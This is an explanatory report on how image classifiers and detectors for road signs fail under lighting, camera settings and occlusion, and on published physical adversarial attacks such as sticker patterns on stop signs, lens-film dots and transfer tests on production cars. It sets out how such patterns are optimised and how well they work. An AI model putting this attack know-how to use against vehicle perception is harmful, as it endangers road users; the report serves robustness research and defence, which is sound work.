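# Image classifiers under stickers, partial occlusion, camera settings and lighting: documented failures and defences

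## How a camera image becomes a label, and where it can go wrong

An image classifier is a computer model that takes a digital image, usually cropped around one object, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop" or "speed limit 25". Most are neural networks, which developers train by adjusting millions of internal numbers until the network's labels match the ones people gave to a large set of training photographs. Cars use these models to read road signs. They are very accurate on photographs that resemble the training set, but their accuracy can fall a long way when a branch covers part of the object, the light changes or the camera is set differently, even though a person would still recognise the object at once. People can also cause such errors on purpose, as Eykholt and colleagues did by putting black and white stickers on a stop sign. Researchers use "robustness" to mean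 how accurate a model remains under such changes.

### From the sign to the sensor

A stop sign reflects light from the sun or a headlamp towards a camera. Before the light reaches the camera, a shadow can cross the lettering, fog can scatter the light, or mud, snow or a sticker can hide some of the paint. These change the image, although the sign is still a stop sign. *Strategies for Robust Image Classification* (Cavey, Dolan and Stock, 2020) separates such changes, which exist whatever camera is used, from changes introduced by taking the picture. The network receives only an array of numbers, with nothing to mark which kind of change occurred.

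The lens then focuses the light onto the sensor, a grid of light-sensitive cells. A faulty cell can produce a dead pixel, which stays black, a stuck pixel, which shows a fixed colour, or a hot pixel, which is too bright. When Cavey and colleagues altered one to five pixels per image, mean accuracy generally fell linearly with the number of altered pixels. Their images were very small, so each pixel made up a larger share of the image than it would in one from a car's camera.

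Aperture, shutter speed and ISO control how bright the picture is. The aperture is the opening in the lens, and the f-number N is the focal length divided by the opening's diameter, so a larger N means a smaller opening. Going from f/8 to f/11 halves the light. A wide aperture also gives a shallow depth of field, the range of distances that appear sharp, and a sign outside that range looks blurred. The shutter speed is the time t during which the sensor collects light. A longer time brightens the picture but blurs anything that moves relative to the camera. ISO is the sensor's sensitivity setting. Raising it brightens the picture without collecting more light, but makes noise, the random speckle in the signal, more visible. Photographers measure changes in all three in stops, and one stop doubles or halves the recorded brightness.

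A single number, the exposure value, combines the settings. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025), in *SNAP*, a benchmark of objects photographed across hundreds of camera settings, give the standard formula, with t in seconds:

EV = log₂(N²/t) − log₂(ISO/100)

At f/8, 1/125 s and ISO 100, N²/t is 64 × 125 = 8,000, whose base-2 logarithm is about 13, and the ISO term is zero. At f/8, 1/1000 s and ISO 800, N²/t is 64,000, whose logarithm is about 16, and the ISO term subtracts 3. Both settings give an EV of about 13, so the two pictures are equally bright under the same light. But the first has more motion blur, because a car at 50 km/h travels 11 cm during the first exposure and only 1.4 cm during the second. The second picture collects an eighth of the light, and because light arrives at random, its noise relative to the signal is roughly √8, or 2.8, times as large.

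Under fixed lighting, a higher EV means a darker picture, the opposite of what the name suggests. Kotseruba and Tsotsos therefore sort their photographs by EV offset, the number of stops above or below the best exposure for the scene, which they take to be the one closest to the camera's automatic choice. Under their brighter lamps, the best exposure is EV 11, so a photograph taken at EV 13 has an offset of −2 and received a quarter of the light that the best exposure would give.

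In poor light, there may be no good camera setting. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, 2024) points out that a night photograph can have shallow focus, motion blur and noise at once, and that shortening the exposure to reduce the blur may just replace it with noise. A test that adds blur and noise to separate copies of a clean picture doesn't reproduce this combination.

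### From the sensor to the label

A processor in the camera turns the sensor's output into a picture, using steps that manufacturers designed to please the human eye. Each sensor cell sits under a coloured filter and records only red, green or blue, so the processor fills in the missing colours (demosaicing). It also scales the colour channels so that white objects look white under the current lighting (white balance), compresses the range of brightness to fit an ordinary image file (tone mapping), and applies a standard brightness curve (gamma).

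These processing steps also matter to a classifier. *ISP4ML* (Hansen, Vilkin and colleagues, 2019) simulated raw sensor data from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained the same small networks once on the raw data and once on the processed pictures. Processing raised accuracy by an average of 7.0 percentage points. Tone mapping and a simple correction of the black level accounted for most of that gain. Removing noise added less than a third of a point and sometimes lowered accuracy, perhaps because it also removes fine detail. Larger networks gained less. The accuracy of ResNet-101, a widely used deep network, rose from 70.07% to 72.34%. The signal recorded by the sensor limits the final image, as *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) notes, so processing cannot restore lettering lost in glare.

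Cameras also leave traces in a picture that a viewer would probably think irrelevant. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) reports a test of visual encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for comparison with other pictures. Given a photograph of an object, each encoder had to find a second photograph of the same object, taken with a different type of camera. Every encoder did worse when the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the first photograph.

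Similar-looking damage to an image can have different causes. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) sorts image changes by whether they arise in the environment, the sensor and optics, the processing, or the transfer of the file. Its main example is blur. Poor focus blurs objects by an amount that depends on their distance, movement blurs the picture along a direction, and smoothing by the processor often blurs it evenly. A model that copes with the artificial blur in a standard test may still fail on a sign blurred by motion.

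Next, software crops out the sign and resizes the crop to the network's input size. A distant sign may fill only a few dozen pixels. Framing can greatly affect accuracy. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) printed 20 ImageNet pictures and photographed them with automatic exposure. Under the same lamps, average accuracy over 12 model configurations was 53.9% with small prints and a wide view, and 87.6% with larger prints of the same pictures and a closer zoom.

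The classifier finally computes a raw score y for every label on its list, and a function called softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to one:

share of label k = exp(y_k) / Σ_m exp(y_m)

If "stop" scores 4, "yield" scores 3 and all other labels score far lower, the shares are about 73% for "stop" and 27% for "yield", so the output is "stop". A change to the image that lowers the "stop" score and raises the "yield" score by slightly more than half a point each is enough to change the output to "yield". Because the shares always add up to one, even a black frame gets a sign label.

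### Classifier, detector and vehicle

A moving car's camera captures a whole scene rather than a cropped image of a sign, so a detector has to find the objects, draw a box around each and label it. It can miss the sign altogether or label it wrongly. According to a 2025 guide to attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute, detectors are harder to attack than classifiers because the attack has to succeed in several candidate boxes of different sizes.

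The vehicle system runs the detector on a stream of video frames and decides what to show the driver or whether to brake. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested attacks on commercial cars and found that many of these systems keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it. An error in one frame may then have no effect on the car. If an attack hid a sign in each frame with probability 0.9, and the frames were independent (successive video frames are not), it would hide the sign in all ten of ten frames only 35% of the time.

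### Three ways an image can change

Ordinary variation in light, weather, distance and camera settings causes errors mainly through distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it processes in use. Formally, the joint distribution of images x and labels y in training, P_train(x, y), differs from the one in use, P_use(x, y). In the cases this report covers, the object keeps its label and only its appearance becomes unusual, which statisticians call covariate shift.

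Training photographs cover camera settings unevenly. Kotseruba and Tsotsos examined 13 widely used collections containing 1.3 billion images. Only 3.3% of the images had all three settings recorded, but among photographs with camera data, 72% used automatic exposure, and the settings clustered around a few values, such as ISO 100, 200 and 400. In an earlier paper, *A Possible Reason for why Data-Driven Beats Theory-Driven Computer Vision* (2019), Tsotsos, Kotseruba and colleagues found that nearly 90% of the photographs in COCO, a standard collection for training detectors, had short exposure times and ISO values up to 800. Four detectors trained on COCO performed as expected in that range and erratically outside it. Tsotsos and colleagues acknowledge that some of this variation may be due to the small number of test photographs at the rarer settings.

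Ordinary occlusion occurs when something that happens to be there, such as a branch, a parked van or a lump of snow, covers part of the object. It removes information, sometimes the part that distinguishes one sign from another, but it is not positioned to exploit a model's weak points.

An attacker can also optimise a pattern against a model. They define a set of permitted changes, such as every printed pattern that fits inside a given rectangle, and search for the one that maximises the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. If the model is a neural network, a computer can use calculus to find how to change each pixel slightly to raise the loss, and so improve the pattern step by step. To work on a real sign, the pattern must also remain effective after printing and camera processing, and across different distances, viewing angles and lighting.

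Good accuracy under ordinary variation is weak evidence of accuracy under attack. Average accuracy is the share of images labelled correctly under whatever changes happen to occur, while accuracy against an attacker is the share labelled correctly under the worst δ in S for each image. A colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible patches has about 18,000 digits. A model could make no errors on a million photographs with random patches even if S contains a pattern that defeats it on nearly every image. Random testing would almost never find that pattern, but an attacker can use optimisation to search for it directly.

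The cases differ in how the change to the image was chosen, and intent alone does not show that. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by simply cropping, masking or blurring the images.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the target model and can compute the pattern on it directly. Few real attackers know this much, but assuming they do shows the worst case, so it is the right assumption for testing a defence. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the pattern on another model and then tries it on the target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between labels, but a pattern that fools one target may not fool another.

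### Measuring robustness

If a classifier correctly labels 900 of 1,000 test images of signs, its accuracy is 90%. Suppose an attack then causes it to mislabel 630 of those 900. The attack success rate is the share of images labelled correctly when clean that the classifier mislabels under attack, here 630/900, or 70%. Accuracy under attack is 270/1,000, or 27%. Some papers count an attack as successful only if the classifier gives a label that the attacker chose in advance, which is harder to achieve and gives lower success rates.

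A low attack success rate may only mean that the attack was weak. NIST recounts how Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 published defences by designing attacks for each one. Certified accuracy avoids this problem. It is the share of test images for which a mathematical proof guarantees the right label for every patch within stated limits on size and shape. If the proof covers 200 of the 1,000 images, certified accuracy is 20%. If accuracy is 27% under an attack that keeps to the same limits, true worst-case accuracy is between 20% and 27%, because the proof gives a lower bound and the attack gives an upper bound. The guarantee does not cover patches larger than the proof allowed.

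For camera settings the difficulty is that several change together. Photographs at high ISO are mostly photographs taken in the dark, so a plain comparison with low-ISO photographs would blame ISO for the darkness. Drenkow and colleagues instead estimate an average causal effect,

E[M | do(V = v′)] − E[M | do(V = v)]

where M is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, V is the setting, and do(V = v) stands for the hypothetical case in which every image had been captured at the value v. The result is the change in accuracy due to that setting alone, provided that their diagram of which factors influence which is right.

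### Four responses

A developer can add darkened, covered or attacked images, with their correct labels, to the training set. Training on attacked images makes a model more resistant, but it takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on clean images. The developer can also mask out a suspected patch or clean up noise before classifying, though this may remove something useful too. A third option is to choose camera settings that suit the model, since automatic exposure is designed to produce pictures that please people. The evidence for this is mixed. On 20 images from an existing benchmark, Yuan and colleagues found that Lens, a method that picks the exposure at which the model is most confident, reached 49.0% accuracy, against 28.4% for automatic exposure. But automatic exposure was slightly more accurate in all four of their own set-ups with printed images. Using the correct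 label to choose the best exposure for each image still did far better than either method, but that figure overstates the benefit because it counts an image as correct if any one of 27 exposures happens to give the right label. Finally, the model can estimate a hidden quantity that represents what happened to the image, such as how far the object has shifted or how dark the picture has become, and use that estimate to choose the label, as a model called deep CAMA does.

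## Stickers on a stop sign

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues stuck black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a neural network then labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in most of their pictures. Most earlier attacks had altered the digital image, which requires access to the computer that processes it, but this one requires access only to the sign. The stickers are visible but look like graffiti, which people are used to seeing on signs and tend to ignore. The paper appeared at CVPR, a large computer vision conference, in 2018, and later researchers of road-sign attacks adopted its two test networks as standard targets.

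### How the pattern is computed

Eykholt and colleagues named their method Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. It is a white-box attack in which a computer searches for the pattern δ, a change of colour at each point of the sign, that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over i of J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y* )

Here f is the classifier, the xᵢ are pictures of the sign, and y* is the wrong label that the attacker has chosen.

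M is the mask, a grid with ones where stickers may go and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying δ by M deletes every change outside the stickers. This keeps the pattern off the background, which an attacker can't control and changes as the car moves. The mask also lets the attacker choose a sticker shape that looks innocent. The attack's success depended on where the mask was placed, and the researchers suggest that a network relies on some parts of a sign more than others.

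The term λ‖M·δ‖ penalises large changes. The bars denote a norm, which measures the overall size of the change, such as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The factor λ sets how heavily size counts relative to the other two terms, so a larger λ gives a fainter pattern. Eykholt and colleagues raised λ to keep the change subtle when they altered only the arrow on a right-turn sign. The network then gave their target label, "stop", in 11 of 15 photographs, never with a probability above 0.52.

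NPS is the non-printability score, which the method needs because a printer cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can show. For each colour in the pattern, the computer multiplies together the distances to every printable colour. It then adds up the products for all the colours in the pattern. A printable colour has a product of zero because its distance to itself is zero. For example, if a printer can produce only black (0) and white (1), a mid-grey of 0.5 scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, a near-black of 0.1 scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and pure black scores 0. Minimising the score therefore moves the pattern towards colours that the printer can reproduce at least approximately.

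The last term makes the pattern work from a moving car. J is the loss against the wrong label, y*, so it is small when the network gives y* a high probability. The pictures xᵢ include real photographs of the sign from different distances and angles and in different light, and copies that the researchers cropped, brightened or distorted by computer. They used real photographs because they suspected that computer-made variations would miss some physical effects. Tᵢ fits the pattern to each picture, so if the sign is rotated in picture i, Tᵢ rotates the stickers with it.

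An invented example with photographs from 10, 20 and 40 feet shows the effect of averaging. J is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the wrong label, y*. Pattern A gives that label a probability of 90% at 10 feet but only 2% at the other two distances, so its losses are 0.1, 3.9 and 3.9, and their average is 2.6. Pattern B gives it 55% at every distance, for an average loss of 0.6. Minimising the average loss therefore selects B, which makes the wrong label the most probable in all three photographs, whereas using the 10-foot photograph alone would select A, which fails at 20 and 40 feet.

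The same thing happens at each small step of the search. If a change to the pattern helps in one photograph and hurts in another, the two effects largely cancel in the average, while a change that helps in nearly all the photographs is kept. This is probably why fine detail drops out, since it blurs when the sign is far away and fills only a few pixels. But the average covers only the sampled conditions, and it can be low even if the pattern fails in a few of them.

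### Results on two classifiers

Eykholt and colleagues built both target networks themselves. LISA-CNN has three convolutional layers, which scan the image for small local patterns, and a final layer that combines the results. The team trained it on the 17 most common signs in LISA, a collection of American road-sign images, and the network labelled 91% of test images correctly. They trained GTSRB-CNN on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, but replaced the German stop signs with American ones because they had no German sign for the physical tests. This network labelled 95.7% of test images correctly, and 99.4% of 181 stop-sign photographs that the team took.

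For the lab test, the researchers photographed the sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. They counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the altered sign the target label and labelled a clean sign correctly from the same position. For the road test, they fixed a phone to a car, began filming about 250 feet from the sign, drove straight towards it at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. LISA-CNN labelled the clean sign correctly in every lab photograph and every classified frame.

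Stickers arranged like abstract art made LISA-CNN output "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 lab photographs and in 84.8% of the drive-by frames. Stickers arranged as graffiti lettering did so in 10 of the 15 photographs. The five failures were all at 5 or 10 feet, and the researchers think the stickers may not have lined up exactly with the computed regions. A full-size poster of a stop sign with a faint pattern over its whole surface succeeded in every lab photograph and every frame.

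Some of these attacks succeeded only by a small margin. In a photograph taken from 5 feet away and 45 degrees to the side, LISA-CNN gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31. A slightly different photograph might have reversed the order.

For GTSRB-CNN, the target label was "Speed Limit 80". The network gave that label from 12 of the 15 positions, the reported success rate of 80%. It gave "keep right" once and "stop" twice, so it mislabelled the sign from 13 positions, or 87%. It often assigned very high probabilities to the wrong labels, including 0.99 at 25, 30 and 40 feet. With only 15 photographs, each one shifts the lab success rate by almost 7 percentage points. If the positions were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval around the 80% would run from about 52% to 96%. In the drive-by test, the attack succeeded in 87.5% of frames.

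### How far the result carries

The weakness was not limited to these two road-sign networks, which were small even for 2017. The researchers also attacked Inception-v3, a much larger network trained on ImageNet, by putting stickers on household objects. With one sticker on a microwave, Inception-v3 labelled it a phone in 9 of 10 photographs. With a sticker on a coffee mug, it labelled the mug a "cash machine" in 10 of 14 and never a mug. The camera was much closer in these tests, at 8 to 32 inches for the mug, so they provide little evidence about the effect of distance.

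The attack also assumed full knowledge of the target, and Eykholt and colleagues left open whether it would work without that. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) tested this in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, computing RP2 patches on the two old networks and trying them on four newer ones. On the German signs, the accuracy of ResNet-18 fell from 96.0% to 50.4%, and that of ViT-B/16, a transformer, from 99.0% to 58.9%. Swin-T, another transformer, held up best, falling from 99.5% to 66.9%. The newer designs are evidently still vulnerable, although some of each drop may come simply from the patch hiding part of the sign.

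Eykholt and colleagues cropped the sign by hand before each classification so that it matched the pictures they had used to compute the sticker pattern. When they let the crop shift at random, as long as most of the sign stayed inside it, the art-like stickers produced the target label only 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The networks still gave some wrong label 90% and 100% of the time, respectively, so loose cropping mainly reduced the attacker's control over which wrong label came out. The paper doesn't give the accuracy on clean signs under the same loose crops, and the cropping itself may have caused some of these errors.

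The lighting was uncontrolled and ranged from indoor lamps to daylight, so the experiment can't show how the success rate depends on light.

### The dispute over detectors

In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) raised the more basic objection that a car needs a detector, not a classifier for close-up crops of road signs. They ran two standard pre-trained detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos of the altered signs. Both found the stop sign in every photograph, and in the videos they detected the altered signs about as well as clean ones.

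Lu and colleagues offered several explanations. Cropping tightly and resizing to a standard size removes most of the effect of distance and angle, so the pattern may never have had to work despite changes in either. The classifiers also used images of only 32 by 32 pixels, whereas each prediction in YOLO draws on at least 64 by 64, so an attacker might have to disturb more pixels. Detectors also place their boxes imprecisely. Researchers usually count a box as correct if its overlap with the true box, divided by their combined area (counting the overlap once), is at least 0.5. A box of the right size shifted sideways by a third of its width just passes, because the overlap is 2/3 of a box and the combined area is 4/3. A pattern would have to work wherever it landed inside such a box.

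The experiment is sound, but it tested whether stickers computed for one model would fool another. Eykholt and colleagues had computed the stickers to make a road-sign classifier output a speed limit, and YOLO's 80 labels include stop signs but no speed limits. The stickers' failure on YOLO doesn't show that stickers computed for YOLO would fail too. The loose-crop results are also evidence against imprecise boxes as the main explanation, because most of the errors remained when the crop was shifted. Lu and colleagues said only that nobody had yet produced a physical object that fooled a detector, and that detectors were not necessarily immune.

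Within about two months, both groups had produced a stop sign that fooled an object detector. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, computed patterns directly against the detector Faster R-CNN, printed them and stuck them over a real stop sign. To fool the detector, they had to change the whole face of the sign drastically. Patterns confined to a small region, as stickers would be, occasionally worked in digital images of distant signs but failed on nearer ones.

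The other group did succeed with stickers. That December, their blog post *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017) reported that YOLO and Faster R-CNN detected their stickered sign only from about 3 to 4 feet away, too late for a car to brake. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) gave the method and the numbers. Their target, YOLO v2, divides the image into 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each, or 1,805 boxes in all. To hide the sign, the attacker has to push the probability of "stop sign" below the detection threshold in every box. The researchers therefore replaced J with the highest "stop sign" probability in any box, since lowering the maximum eventually lowers all the others. Their first patterns stopped working when the sign moved to another part of the picture,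 so they placed and rotated the sign at random in the scene at each step of the search.

The researchers altered stop signs with either two rectangular stickers or a poster that covered the whole sign. They filmed the signs while approaching from 30 feet away and counted the frames in which the detector found no stop sign. They did not use Faster R-CNN to compute the stickers or poster, so its results measure how well the attack transfers to another detector.

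| Frames with no stop sign detected | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2, stickers | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) |
| YOLO v2, poster | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 156 of 215 (72.5%) |
| Faster R-CNN, stickers | 146 of 248 (58.9%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |
| Faster R-CNN, poster | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) |

These figures are evidence against the claim that no physical pattern could fool a detector, but the paper gives no matching count for a clean sign, and detectors miss clean signs too. Lu, Sibai and Fabry filmed a clean sign near each of theirs. Faster R-CNN detected their most heavily altered sign in 78 of 209 frames (37%) and the clean one in 151 of 205 (74%), so the pattern had a real effect. But it detected one of their milder patterns in 65% of frames and the clean sign next to it in only 58%. Without that comparison, a reader would have credited the pattern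 with hiding the sign in 35% of frames. The clean signs were also smaller, 20 inches across against 30, which makes them harder to detect from far away. Ordinary misses could well account for some or all of the 18.9% in the table, but they are a much less likely explanation for 85% at such short range.

Attacks succeeded less often outdoors in all four rows. Eykholt and colleagues found that poor light, long distances and sharp angles could obscure the pattern's detail, and that the sticker attack often failed once part of the sign was out of the picture. The attack in *ShapeShifter* (2018) went beyond hiding the sign and, in drive-by tests, made Faster R-CNN detect altered stop signs as other objects that the attackers had chosen in advance.

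So Lu and colleagues were wrong to suspect that such patterns might not exist, but right that fooling a classifier is little evidence that a pattern will fool a detector. An attacker has to compute the pattern for a detector, and even then it may work poorly against other detectors.

### Covering the sign, or the pattern on the stickers

Any sticker hides part of the sign, so some of the errors might occur whatever is printed on it. A control for this would be stickers with random content, of the same size and shape and in the same places, photographed from the same positions. Eykholt and colleagues compared the stickered signs only with clean ones.

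*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden backdoors in AI models, comes closest to this control. It compared patches showing an optimised pattern, plain black, random noise, or a road sign that was not among the model's labels, and found that the arbitrary patches were usually weak attacks. In the background of the scene, black and noise patches had no effect at any size, and the unfamiliar sign was much less effective than the optimised pattern. As the patches got smaller, noise and the unfamiliar sign almost always succeeded less than 10% of the time, though small black patches sometimes did better than that when they were on the sign itself.

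Two studies of LISA-CNN show that plain coverings can make it misclassify road signs when someone chooses their position well. Etim and Szefer (2024), in *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, digitally pasted pictures of maple, oak and poplar leaves onto five road-sign images. A program tried many positions, eight rotations and sizes from a tenth to half of the sign's area, then kept the combination that gave the most confident wrong label. It found a combination that caused a wrong label for 10 of the 15 pairs of sign and leaf. With each of the three leaves, LISA-CNN classified the "merge" sign as "pedestrian crossing" with at least 96% confidence. Only the maple leaf caused a wrong label on the stop sign, with 59% confidence, and no leaf changed the label of the yield sign.

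Etim and Szefer (2025), in *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, then added plain black and white rectangles, again digitally, to Street View images of a stop, a yield and a merge sign, looking for a single position that would cause errors on all three. One black rectangle, 40% by 50% of the sign's size, made LISA-CNN label all three "pedestrian crossing", with confidences of 87%, 65% and 88%. The rectangle had no computed pattern, so covering about a fifth of a sign in the right place can be enough to make this network misclassify it.

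The rectangle's colour mattered too. For each size of rectangle, Etim and Szefer averaged the confidence in the wrong label over the three signs, counting a sign as zero if its label stayed correct. For black rectangles, the average rose with size, from about 13% for a small one to 80%, as one would expect if the harm came from hiding more of the sign. For white rectangles, it peaked at 43% and fell to 19% at the largest size, and even the most effective white rectangle left the yield sign correctly labelled. Black and white rectangles of the same size hide the same amount of the sign, so the network must be responding to the rectangle as a shape as well as to the lost information, perhaps because a large dark block resembles part of some other sign.

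The wrong labels also suggest that RP2's art-like stickers did more than cover part of the sign. In the tests with one or two rectangles, 15 of the 16 errors were "pedestrian crossing". The ten errors with leaves were five "pedestrian crossing", four "signal ahead" and one "added lane". LISA-CNN seems to give one of a few labels when much of a sign is hidden, and "Speed Limit 45" isn't one of them. Yet RP2's stickers produced that label from all 15 positions. The comparison slightly favours RP2, because Etim and Szefer weren't aiming for a particular label. But they worked with single digital images, whereas Eykholt and colleagues had to make one set of real stickers work from every position.

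A well-placed sticker can cause a misclassification even when it hides very little of the sign. In *Adversarial Sticker* (2021), researchers optimised only the position and angle of ordinary stickers. A YOLO detector trained on Chinese road signs labelled a "Speed Limit 100" sign as a limit of 40 or 30, although most of the stickers were small and left the symbols on the signs uncovered. The leaf and rectangle studies also used an optimiser to choose positions. None of these studies reports how often a leaf or sticker in a random position causes an error, so their success rates are weak evidence of how often falling leaves cause errors by chance.

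Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, removed the covering almost entirely. They printed six small dots on transparent film and fixed it over the camera lens. A dot that close to the lens is far out of focus, so it appears as a faint coloured smudge. Each pixel under it becomes a mixture:

new pixel = (1 − α) × old pixel + α × dot colour

At α = 0.3, for example, 70% of the original pixel comes through, and a person can easily recognise the object. The researchers first measured how real printed dots look through the camera, then had a computer choose dot positions and colours within the limits they had measured.

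Li and colleagues recorded 1,000 frames of a stop sign through a piece of film with six dots on it, and classified each frame with ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network. The network labelled 605 frames "guitar pick", the target they had chosen, 194 "street sign", the correct label, and 201 something else. Over five such videos with different objects and targets, it gave the target label in about 52% of frames and the correct one in 27%. Some of the errors in the stop sign video probably had nothing to do with the dots, because ResNet-50 correctly labelled only 64% of the clean ImageNet test images of street signs. But it labelled none of those clean images "guitar pick". When Li and colleagues added the dots digitally, it gave that label to 34% of them, which must be due to the pattern, since the dots hid almost nothing. The attack requires access to the camera, but a single piece of film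 then affects every street sign the camera records.

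## Sign recognition in cars that are sold

Eykholt and colleagues designed their stickers using networks they could examine in full. The sign-recognition software in production cars is secret, so an attacker would normally have to rely on a transfer attack. Wang and colleagues tried transfer attacks on four production cars, and most failed.

### Three published attacks on four cars

The four cars came from a list of five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. To protect the manufacturers, the researchers did not reveal which one they left out, and they call the cars C1 to C4. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limit signs, and C2 recognises both, so the researchers had five functions to attack.

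Wang and colleagues chose three attacks that hide a sign from a detector and had already transferred between models in physical tests: the 2018 version of RP2 for detectors, SIB (Zhao and colleagues, 2019) and FTE (Jia and colleagues, 2022). None of the three teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the original teams. Under the original test conditions, the copies of RP2 and FTE did about as well as the originals and the copy of SIB did better, so poor copying is unlikely to explain the later failures. Wang and colleagues computed each attack's pattern on two stand-in detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. With five functions to test, this gave 30 combinations.

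The researchers set up stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons and drove each car past them at 5 mph, three times per combination. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. For a stop sign, this meant before the car passed it. The cars displayed a new speed limit only when they were halfway past the sign, so the researchers checked for it then.

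All four cars displayed the clean signs in every run. With the stickers on, 28 of the 30 combinations had no effect in any run. The other two, RP2 with Faster R-CNN as the stand-in and SIB with YOLO v5, hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. No attack hid the 25 mph sign from C2. FTE failed on all four cars, although it had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its authors' test.

The overall success rate was 2 in 30, or 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer attacks. The two figures measure different things, because the older papers mostly averaged over video frames and Wang and colleagues counted whole drives past a sign. The 51.6% is an average of 89.8% for FTE, 46.1% for SIB and 18.9% for RP2. The RP2 figure comes from outdoor tests of stickers against Faster R-CNN, for which Eykholt and colleagues reported no matching count for a clean sign.

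Three runs per combination are few, since an attack that worked on half of all drives would still fail all three runs one time in eight. Wang and colleagues point out that testing 14 signs already took over two hours per car, and that the light would have changed during a longer session. They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That figure is generous, because it counts every car sold by all five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four of them.

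### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars were storing signs. To test this, they showed each stationary car a sign for one or three seconds, removed it, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 responded as if the sign were still there, even after a minute, while C1 never did. Ordinary object tracking, which carries a detection over from one video frame to the next, typically lasts three seconds at most. C2, C3 and C4 instead kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location, however long that took.

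This makes hiding a sign much harder than faking one. With ten independent chances to detect the sign, an attack that hides it 90% of the time at each chance succeeds overall only about 35% of the time. A fake sign has to register only once, so one that registers 10% of the time at each chance succeeds overall about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

Memory can't explain all the failures on the real cars, though. All six attacks on C1 failed even though it has no such memory, and both successes were on C2, which does. Those two patterns must have kept C2 from registering the stop sign at any point in the approach, three times in a row. Many of the other patterns may have failed because the cars' detectors differ from the two stand-ins. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential major factor and leave the other causes open because they couldn't inspect the software. They rule out maps, since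 no map contains a temporary sign on a roof.

### A success rate for the whole approach

To apply the same reasoning to published attacks, Wang and colleagues divide the approach into n distance bands and measure fᵢ, the share of frames in band i in which the attack works. They then define two rates:

SysHA = Π fᵢ^(d/(nvt))

SysAA = 1 − Π (1 − fᵢ)^(d/(nvt))

SysHA is the probability of hiding a sign for the whole approach, and SysAA is the probability of making a fake one appear. The symbol Π means the product of the terms for all n bands. The distance at which the detector first recognises a clean sign is d, the car's speed is v, and the shortest time in which the system can store a sign is t. The car travels vt metres in that time, so it has d/(vt) chances to store the sign. The exponent is the number of chances in each band.

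An attack that works in every frame of one half of the approach and in no frame of the other half has an average success rate of 50%. It would never hide a sign, because the car detects the sign in the half where the attack fails, but it would always fake one, because a single detection is enough. If hiding and faking have the same success rate in each band, faking is at least as likely to succeed overall, because hiding has to work at every chance and faking at only one. With five independent chances and a rate of 50% at each, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and faking 97%.

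Accounting for the car's storage of signs greatly lowers earlier estimates of attack success. In a white-box test, RP2 hid a printed stop sign from the detector YOLO v2 in every frame at 25 to 30 metres, but in only 10.0% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. Its average over six distance bands was 56.8%. If the car needs 5 metres of travel to store a sign, which takes 0.37 seconds at 30 mph, each band's rate counts once, and the probability of hiding the sign is the product of the six rates, or 0.65%. Wang and colleagues averaged the result over three speeds from 25 to 35 mph and storage times from 0.05 to 1 second, and obtained 6.6%.

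| Hiding attack | White-box, average over distance | White-box, whole approach | Transfer, average over distance | Transfer, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

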